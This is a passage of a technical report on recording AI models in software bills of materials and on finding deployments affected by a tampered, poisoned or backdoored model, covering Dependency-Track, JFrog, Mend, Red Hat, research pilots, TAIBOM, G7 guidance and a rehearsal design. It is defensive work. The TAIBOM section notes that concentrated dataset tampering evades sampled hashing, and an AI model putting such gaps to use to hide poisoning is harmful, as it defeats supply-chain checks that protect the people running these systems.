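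Ranges are worse still when only some commits are bad. Suppose an attacker tampered with `letters-7b` in a commit beginning with `3f`, and the owner repaired it in one beginning with `b8`. If Dependency-Track sorts hashes as text, a range from the first commit to the second includes about 47% of all possible commit hashes, regardless of date, and could easily miss some of the bad ones. The analyst should enter each bad commit as an exact version.

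After saving the record, the analyst can wait for the next scheduled analysis or start one by hand. Dependency-Track analyses whole projects, not single components, and gives manual requests priority over uploads and scheduled runs. A short script using the Go library can request an analysis of every project. Dependency-Track compares the advisory with its own stored records, so the analysis doesn't depend on Hugging Face and still works after the hub has removed the repository.

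The search should include systems that Brackwell has already retired. Since version 4.11, Dependency-Track has let users switch between active and inactive projects in the list of those affected by a vulnerability. Version 5.0 can also delete inactive project versions after a set time, which keeps the database small but removes the evidence of what used to run. Brackwell should keep inactive versions for at least as long as it keeps its security logs.

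In Dependency-Track version 5, a team can write rules that suppress findings before anyone sees them, and the platform sends no notification for a suppressed finding. A rule that hides everything in test systems would also hide a private advisory there, where people try out unfamiliar models. If Brackwell has enabled outside services such as Snyk or OSS Index, Dependency-Track may send them the names of Brackwell's components, including private models. Dependency-Track's *Internal components* describes how to mark a component as internal, which keeps its details from those services while Brackwell's own advisories still apply to it.

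If a public record for the same model appears later, Brackwell will get a second finding, because Dependency-Track links equivalent identifiers but doesn't merge their findings. The analyst can then retire the private record.

For three deployments, all this is more work than reading HiddenLayer's seven names and running a text search. A private advisory becomes worthwhile when there are hundreds of projects or when new ones keep arriving. If a team adds the fake model to a project in July from an old copy, the advisory triggers an alert at the next upload, whereas a one-off search in May would have missed it.

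### JFrog, Mend and Red Hat

The other platforms differ most in where their warnings about models come from. Except where noted, the descriptions below are the vendors' own.

| | What it records about a model | How it warns about a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency-Track | Name, package URL, hashes, properties | The team's own advisories and policies |
| JFrog | A record with 13 fields, plus the files if they are in Artifactory | JFrog's own malware detection |
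| Mend | Hugging Face and Kaggle models that a company uses | Mend's own safety statuses and identifiers |
| Red Hat | CycloneDX components of the model type | No warnings described |

According to JFrog's *ML Models*, the company's scanner, Xray, looks for models in Artifactory and inside container images, and recognizes 24 file extensions, including `.gguf` and `.safetensors`. Xray checks Hugging Face models for malicious content, but if it recognizes a model only by its file format, it lists the model without this check. JFrog describes CVE detection as "not applicable" to models because they lack traditional software vulnerabilities, a position close to NVIDIA's.

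Unlike Dependency-Track, which holds only records, Artifactory holds the files themselves, so JFrog can scan them again as its detection improves. Customers still depend on JFrog to recognize a malicious file, and the documentation gives no figures for how often it does.

JFrog keeps its inventory records in a separate product, AI Catalog. Each record has 13 fields, including a package URL and a dataset name or checksum, but none for a parent model. JFrog makes one record per version for models that a company trains itself, but only one per model for packages and hosted models. Two deployments that use different commits of `letters-7b` may therefore share a record. The search box described in JFrog's *View, Edit, and Export ML-BOM* filters the fields of one model's record, so it can't search across all models.

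JFrog can export these records as CycloneDX 1.7, which a team could load into Dependency-Track 5.1, but the identifiers may not match those in advisories. JFrog's example for a company's own model is `pkg:jfrog-ml/credit_risk_catboost@v005`, and its example for a hosted Google model begins with `pkg:generic`. If Brackwell had registered its copy of `letters-7b` as a custom model, an advisory for `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/letters-7b` would not match it. The advisory would need a second entry with JFrog's identifier.

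The `pkg:generic` form is useful for deployment C. If the provider announced a fault in a hosted model, Brackwell could write a private advisory for that identifier and find every project that calls the model. But the identifier in the hosted example has no version, so Brackwell couldn't limit the advisory to the period when the model was faulty.

Mend comes closest to giving models the automatic warnings that scanners give for libraries. According to Mend's *Risks in AI Components*, its scanner queues suspicious models for human reviewers, who issue an MSC identifier if they confirm a model is malicious. Mend's *Hugging Face Unsafe Models* describes a related service that reviews Hugging Face's own warnings and labels each one confirmed or false. This could save customers a lot of time on false alarms, such as the one Mend found for `Bingsu/adetailer`, an image-detection model.

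The service is weaker against new attacks. Mend chooses which warnings to review partly by the model's download count, so a warning about an obscure new repository may wait for review. Mend also starts from Hugging Face's warnings, and Hugging Face's scanners raised none for `mistral-7b-utterance` in November. Unless Mend's separate scanner caught it, that model would have had the status "No Findings", which a hurried reader could take to mean "safe". Most of the confirmed cases Mend publishes as examples are demonstrations that open a web browser or print a message. They show that reviewers can confirm a file runs code, but not how quickly Mend recognizes a real attack.

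An entry in Red Hat's public issue tracker describes how Trusted Profile Analyzer, a Red Hat product based on the open-source project Trustify, handles AIBOMs. It reads CycloneDX 1.6 files, finds components of the type `machine-learning-model` and labels them as AI models on screen. The entry was written for another product, Advanced Cluster Security, which protects container systems. For that product, Red Hat puts both vulnerability scanning of models and matching them with CVEs "out of scope in this phase". Trusted Profile Analyzer's labels make it easy to list a company's models, which is a useful start for a manual search.

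Anchore's *Open source AI models*, a page advertising an October 2026 webinar, states that most SBOMs leave models out entirely. Anchore sells tools for producing SBOMs and gives no count to support the claim. But if the claim is even roughly right, whether anyone has entered the models into these platforms matters more than how the platforms differ.

### What a platform knows about a running deployment

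Dependency-Track analyzes only the records uploaded to it. In version 5.1, each project page shows when the last record arrived and when the last analysis ran. For deployment B, the page might show a record from January and an analysis from two hours ago. That analysis compared the January record with today's advisories but didn't check the server, which may have fetched a different model since January.

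Tools that upload records from running containers only partly solve this. The Go library's documentation mentions one, sbom-operator, which can cover every container in a Kubernetes cluster. But a scan of the container image misses a model that the program downloads when it starts.

The better fix is to have the start-up script write the record. After downloading the model, the script can read the commit from the Hugging Face cache, compute the file hashes and upload a new project version. Deployment B's entry would then have a package URL and commit that advisories can match, and the older project versions would show what ran before. If the upload fails, the script should save the record locally and let the service start, so that an inventory outage doesn't also stop the mail room.

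Two hundred deployments that each uploaded a record daily would produce 219,000 records in three years, nearly as many as the largest installations that Dependency-Track mentions. Uploading only when the commit, a file hash or the settings have changed would avoid most of them. The script would then need to send a short daily signal to a log, so that an analyst could tell an unchanged deployment from one that has stopped reporting.

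Even a record made at start-up leaves out what happens afterwards. An operator may load another adapter without restarting the service, and a program may have permission to run repository code without doing so. Dependency-Track can store the `trust_remote_code` setting as a custom property, but only the server's logs can show whether the code ran.

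## Trials of AI inventories and what official guidance expects

The documentation for platforms such as Dependency-Track describes what a team can record and search for, but only testing can show whether an inventory helps people find affected deployments sooner. Several research groups have built and tested AI inventories since 2025, and the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have published a list of recommended fields. The trials measured outcomes such as the accuracy of CVE matching and the time analysts spend on routine checks, but none measured how long it takes to find affected deployments.

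### Three pilots at Johns Hopkins

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large US research centre. In the first, called Smurf, the team designed an AIBOM form with ten categories, including training, testing, deployment and ethical considerations. The form had three problems. Readers couldn't tell from a complete form whether the model was secure. Many answers relied on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could check. And people had to fill it in by hand, which wasn't practical for large numbers of models.

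In the second pilot, the team applied the form to OPAL (On-Premise APL Large Language Models), the laboratory's internal generative AI platform, and completed the form for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. The paper reports lessons from this pilot but no measurements. Meta had never published the information needed to answer many of the questions, so the team recommended accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and recording the source of every other answer. It also recommended separate questions for developers, who know the training data, and for deployers, who know which patches they have installed.

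The team concluded that a bill of materials can list the contents of an AI system but not how those contents interact to create a vulnerability, which is a good reason not to treat an AIBOM as proof that a model is safe. This limitation matters less in an exposure search, where the component is already known to be bad and the analyst only needs to locate it. But the problems with Smurf do matter there, because a search that relies on unchecked or outdated answers can miss deployments.

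In the third pilot, the team replaced the questionnaire with automatic checks and called the result AIRS (AI Risk Scanning). Eight of its 41 fields are mandatory, including the model's identifier, its version or commit, and a SHA-256 hash of every weight, configuration and tokenizer file. An analyst could use these fields to search by revision or file hash. A record that meets only the minimum rules of SPDX's AI profile may not support such searches.

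AIRS would be less useful for the other searches. The parent model field is recommended but not mandatory. The only field about training data is an optional cutoff date, so a search for LAION-5B would find nothing. AIRS also covers the model's files but not the systems that use them, so Brackwell would still need another record to trace a bad file to a running deployment and its owner.

The team tested AIRS on a version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with its weights stored at four bits each. A loading policy accepted only safe file formats and compared each file's hash with the expected one. The policy accepted the genuine safetensors file, blocked a file in PyTorch's pickle format, and rejected a copy of the weights in which the team had changed one byte. Testing three files is enough to show that the checks work as designed, but not to estimate how often they would stop a real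 attack.

The loading policy also wrote a signed log of each decision, with the time and details of the file. This log may be the most useful part of AIRS for an exposure search, because it records what a program tried to load rather than what someone expected it to.

AIRS also includes tests of the model's behaviour. One is meant to detect contaminated data from the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text. Such tests are usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test scored 0.646, compared with 0.512 in a control run. The sample size was 30. If that means 30 contaminated and 30 clean items, the 95% confidence interval for the higher score runs from about 0.51 to 0.79. These results support Nathanson and colleagues' recommendation to use the behavioural tests to decide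 what to examine further, not to approve a model.

### Inventories written while a job runs

Petar Radanliev of the University of Oxford and three colleagues published three papers in 2026 about software that generates inventories automatically. The software lists a job's components before the job starts, then monitors which libraries the job loads as it runs. In two of the papers, the software also uses this evidence to generate VEX statements.

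| Paper | Setting | Work tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* | Four secure research environments, partly simulated | 17 data science workflows with 6,520 components | CVE matching with 96.2% precision and 91.4% recall |
| *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* | Three controlled environments | Anonymization, data processing and logistic regression | 98.6% agreement when the team repeated a job |
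| *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* | Containers on cloud servers | AI agents with Hugging Face models, prompts and tools, about 10,000 components in all | Precision rose from 0.71 to 0.96 |

Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real matches that the software finds. A recall of 91.4% means the software missed about one real match in twelve, mainly because of undeclared dependencies and unclear version numbers in older Debian containers. That is a respectable result for routine patching, but after a serious disclosure, the software could miss the vulnerable component.

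All three experiments matched components against ordinary software vulnerabilities. The first found 181 CVEs, and the third used 3,842 from sources such as OSV and GitHub's advisories. None of the three jobs in the second needed a downloaded AI model. The third recorded the hash and revision of each Hugging Face model, but it excluded poisoned models and other attacks during training unless these produced something that ran in the deployed system. The experiments therefore show that software can find flawed libraries around a model, but not that it can find a model with a backdoor or a tampered chat template.

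The sample inventory in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* has problems too. It gives the model the type `ai-model` instead of CycloneDX's `machine-learning-model`, so a search for the standard type would miss it. The model's entry has a SHA-256 hash but no package URL.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* describes two scans of the same project. A direct scan of the folder reported a vulnerability in PyTorch 2.7.1, but a scan of the SBOM that the team had generated reported none. The direct scan had covered a separate Python installation that the SBOM left out. The paper recommends the SBOM method because it gave fewer false warnings, and advises investigating PyTorch separately. A security team should do both scans after a disclosure, since a clean SBOM scan doesn't show whether the SBOM is complete.

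The third and most ambitious experiment aimed to determine whether each flaw was exploitable. The software classified a flaw as exploitable only if the component was present, the conditions for an attack had occurred while the job ran, and the environment's rules allowed the attack. If a flaw in a web library needed an outside connection and the network blocked all of them, the software recorded the flaw as "not affected".

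The jump in precision from 0.71 to 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because the team had no independent list of which flaws were exploitable. It labelled them with the same kind of rules and run-time evidence that it was testing, while the baseline used only component names and versions. The team acknowledges the overlap and describes the results as evidence that the method is feasible. Twelve experts reviewed 250 of the decisions and largely agreed with one another, which helps, but their review doesn't replace tests with real attacks.

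Another headline figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. The paper reports that adding AI components and run-time evidence changed the decision in 31% of AI-specific cases. In one place this is a share of components, although only 17% of those components had any known vulnerability. Elsewhere it is a share of vulnerabilities, but the paper also reports that 54% of them were not exploitable, and each of those should count as a changed decision. The figure deserves little weight without an explanation of these discrepancies.

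The rules also tended to answer "not affected" when the researchers randomly removed 10% to 30% of the run-time records. This is the less safe default for a security team, although the paper calls it conservative. If Brackwell's monitoring failed for an hour, `under_investigation` would be the accurate status for any answer that depended on that hour's records.

Of these papers, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* comes closest to timing a search. Analysts' average time per validation cycle fell from 110 minutes to 41 because the software checked file formats, compared dependencies and looked up CVEs. That is a useful saving on routine work, but the analysts weren't starting from a disclosure and looking for unknown deployments. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* reports a tenfold saving over manual vulnerability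 assessment, but that task also starts with an existing list of components.

### How TAIBOM passes on a warning

If `example-lab` trained `letters-7b` with a vulnerable library, Brackwell's SBOM for deployment A wouldn't show it, because the library was only ever on `example-lab`'s machines. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, in *TAIBOM*, propose a way to pass such information along. TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) links the records of each stage in a model's production:

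```
training data + training code → trained system → weights
weights + configuration + inference code → deployed system
```

Each record has a version, a hash and a digital signature, and it links to the records it depends on. The code records also include an SBOM with any known CVEs. When a new CVE affects a training library, a program can follow the links from the library to the training code, then to the weights, and finally to every system that uses them. It could also follow the links from a withdrawn dataset to a deployment.

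A flaw in the training library compromises the weights only if an attacker exploited it while `example-lab` was training the model. Brackwell should therefore respond to a warning about the library by asking `example-lab` what happened, rather than automatically marking deployment A as vulnerable. A warning about poisoned training data is more serious, because the training process used the bad data directly.

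Signatures can show that a dataset changed after signing, but if an attacker poisoned it before then, they only confirm that everyone has the same poisoned copy. Safronov and colleagues say that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure".

Very large datasets are expensive to hash in full, so they suggest checking a sample. Suppose an attacker alters 250 documents in a signed dataset, each in a different block of data, and a random check covers 1% of the blocks. The chance that it finds at least one altered block is

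1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If all 250 documents are in the same block, the chance of detection is only 1%. A sample that is good at detecting scattered changes can therefore miss concentrated ones almost every time.

Safronov and colleagues released software for TAIBOM, but their evaluation compares its features with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards and includes no trial with users. They also left for future work how to withdraw a signature when a component turns out to be compromised, which is when an exposure search begins. TAIBOM therefore records dependencies well but does not yet have a finished procedure for recalling a compromised component.

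### What governments recommend

CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In June 2025, the G7's cybersecurity agencies set out a concept for an "SBOM for AI" in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, published. The G7 agencies followed it with a list of minimum elements in May 2026.

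The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) states that the listed elements are not mandatory and create no requirements, standards or legislation, although some countries may require certain elements under other laws. France's ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main types of information that the guidance asks for. Most of them would help with one of the searches that Brackwell has had to make:

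| Information in the G7 guidance | Use in an exposure search |
|---|---|
| Component identifiers | Finding a repository or revision |
| Hash values and the algorithm used | Finding a file, and knowing whether a published hash is of the same type |
| Dependencies | Finding a vulnerable library |
| Model lineage and training properties | Finding models made from a bad base |
| Dataset provenance | Finding models trained on withdrawn or poisoned data |
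| Licences, data sensitivity and security controls | Little help in finding a deployment, but some help in judging urgency |

A supplier that filled in all of this would give Brackwell much more information than most model cards do, but Brackwell would still have to record its own deployments and who owns them.

The guidance says an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" by itself for handling vulnerabilities. Organizations should connect it to vulnerability scanners, management tools, and security advisories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. This advice is sensible for flawed libraries but harder to follow for malicious models, because few machine-readable advisories cover them.

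The G7 list supplements the ordinary SBOM rules, which changed two months later, in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than ten countries, replaced an earlier list by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. The new document sets out the minimum data fields for an SBOM, along with practices and processes. An organization that wants to follow both documents should therefore start with CISA's for its software and add the G7 elements for its models and data.

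Because the guidance is voluntary, deployment C's provider can ignore it, but Brackwell could make parts of it binding by writing them into the contract. The most valuable clause would require the provider to supply a hash for each version of the model and the dates it was in service. Brackwell couldn't check the hashes without the model files, but it could compare them with those in an advisory and use the dates to tell whether its customers' questions had gone to the affected version.

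### How to time an exposure search

The missing evidence would not be hard to collect. An organization with a few hundred AI systems could rehearse its response to a vulnerability disclosure, have some teams search for affected systems with the inventory and others without it, and compare their answers with the correct list, which only the organizer has.

The organizer first needs a harmless component that people can search for as if it were dangerous. A small model with a unique text file in its repository would do. The organizer places copies around the company and writes down where each one is, which version it is and when it was in use. The copies should vary in difficulty:

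| Copy | What it tests |
|---|---|
| In a deployment with a complete, pinned record | Whether the basic search works |
| In a deployment that fetched it and replaced it a week later | Whether anyone kept old records or logs |
| In the private registry under another name | Whether the search uses file hashes |
| Quantized, with new file hashes | Whether the records include lineage |
| In a folder on a laptop | Whether the team looks outside the inventory |

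The organizer should also include decoys, such as a model with the same name from a different owner and an earlier revision that the pretend advisory declares safe. Without decoys, a team could get a perfect score by listing every model in the company. The organizer should then wait at least a month before running the test, because records go out of date through restarts and staff changes, and testing fresh records would make the inventory look more accurate than it usually is.

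On the day of the trial, each team receives an advisory modeled on real ones. One might give only a repository name, another only file hashes, and another the name of a dataset. A CVE in an ordinary library would be a useful comparison, since existing scanners should handle it well.

The fairest trial design has three conditions. In the first, teams have only their ordinary tools: file searches, source code searches, endpoint security and network logs. The second adds start-up logs that list each model's repository, commit and file hashes, and the third adds a full AIBOM platform. Comparing the platform with no inventory would probably favour the platform, but it wouldn't show whether the start-up logs alone could have done the same job. Each team should work under all three conditions, with different components in each, so that one unusually good team doesn't skew the result.

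The organizer should record the time at which a team adds each deployment to its list, and then calculate four things:

- the time until the list contained every exposed deployment, if it ever did
- the time at which the team declared the search finished
- the number of exposed deployments that it missed
- the number of false matches

Measuring speed alone could be misleading. Suppose a team has to find 12 deployed copies. With the platform, it correctly lists nine in 25 minutes and stops. With ordinary tools, it lists all 12 in three hours, along with two false matches. The platform would look about seven times faster, but the team using it would have left three copies in place. These numbers are invented, but this could happen in practice because a tidy list of results makes it tempting to stop looking.

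One rehearsal wouldn't establish whether an AIBOM helps teams miss fewer copies. If the true miss rate is 25% with ordinary tools and 10% with an AIBOM, the exercise would need about 100 copies in each condition, or roughly nine searches with 12 copies each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The real number would be higher, because a team that overlooks one renamed copy will probably overlook the others too. Several companies could reach that number by running the same exercise and pooling their results.

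The result should include the time spent keeping the inventory up to date. If an AIBOM saves eight hours of staff time per search but takes ten hours a month to maintain, it saves time overall only if the company does more than 15 searches a year. Faster searches can also limit the damage from an attack. If a malicious model has stolen a server key, finding the model two hours earlier could be worth far more than the analysts' wages.

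Brackwell is too small for the full experiment, but it could run a rehearsal in an afternoon. An engineer could put the marked model in a test copy of deployment A, on the shared disk under a different name, and on a colleague's laptop. A month later, the engineer would give the security team only the file's SHA-256 hash and time the search.
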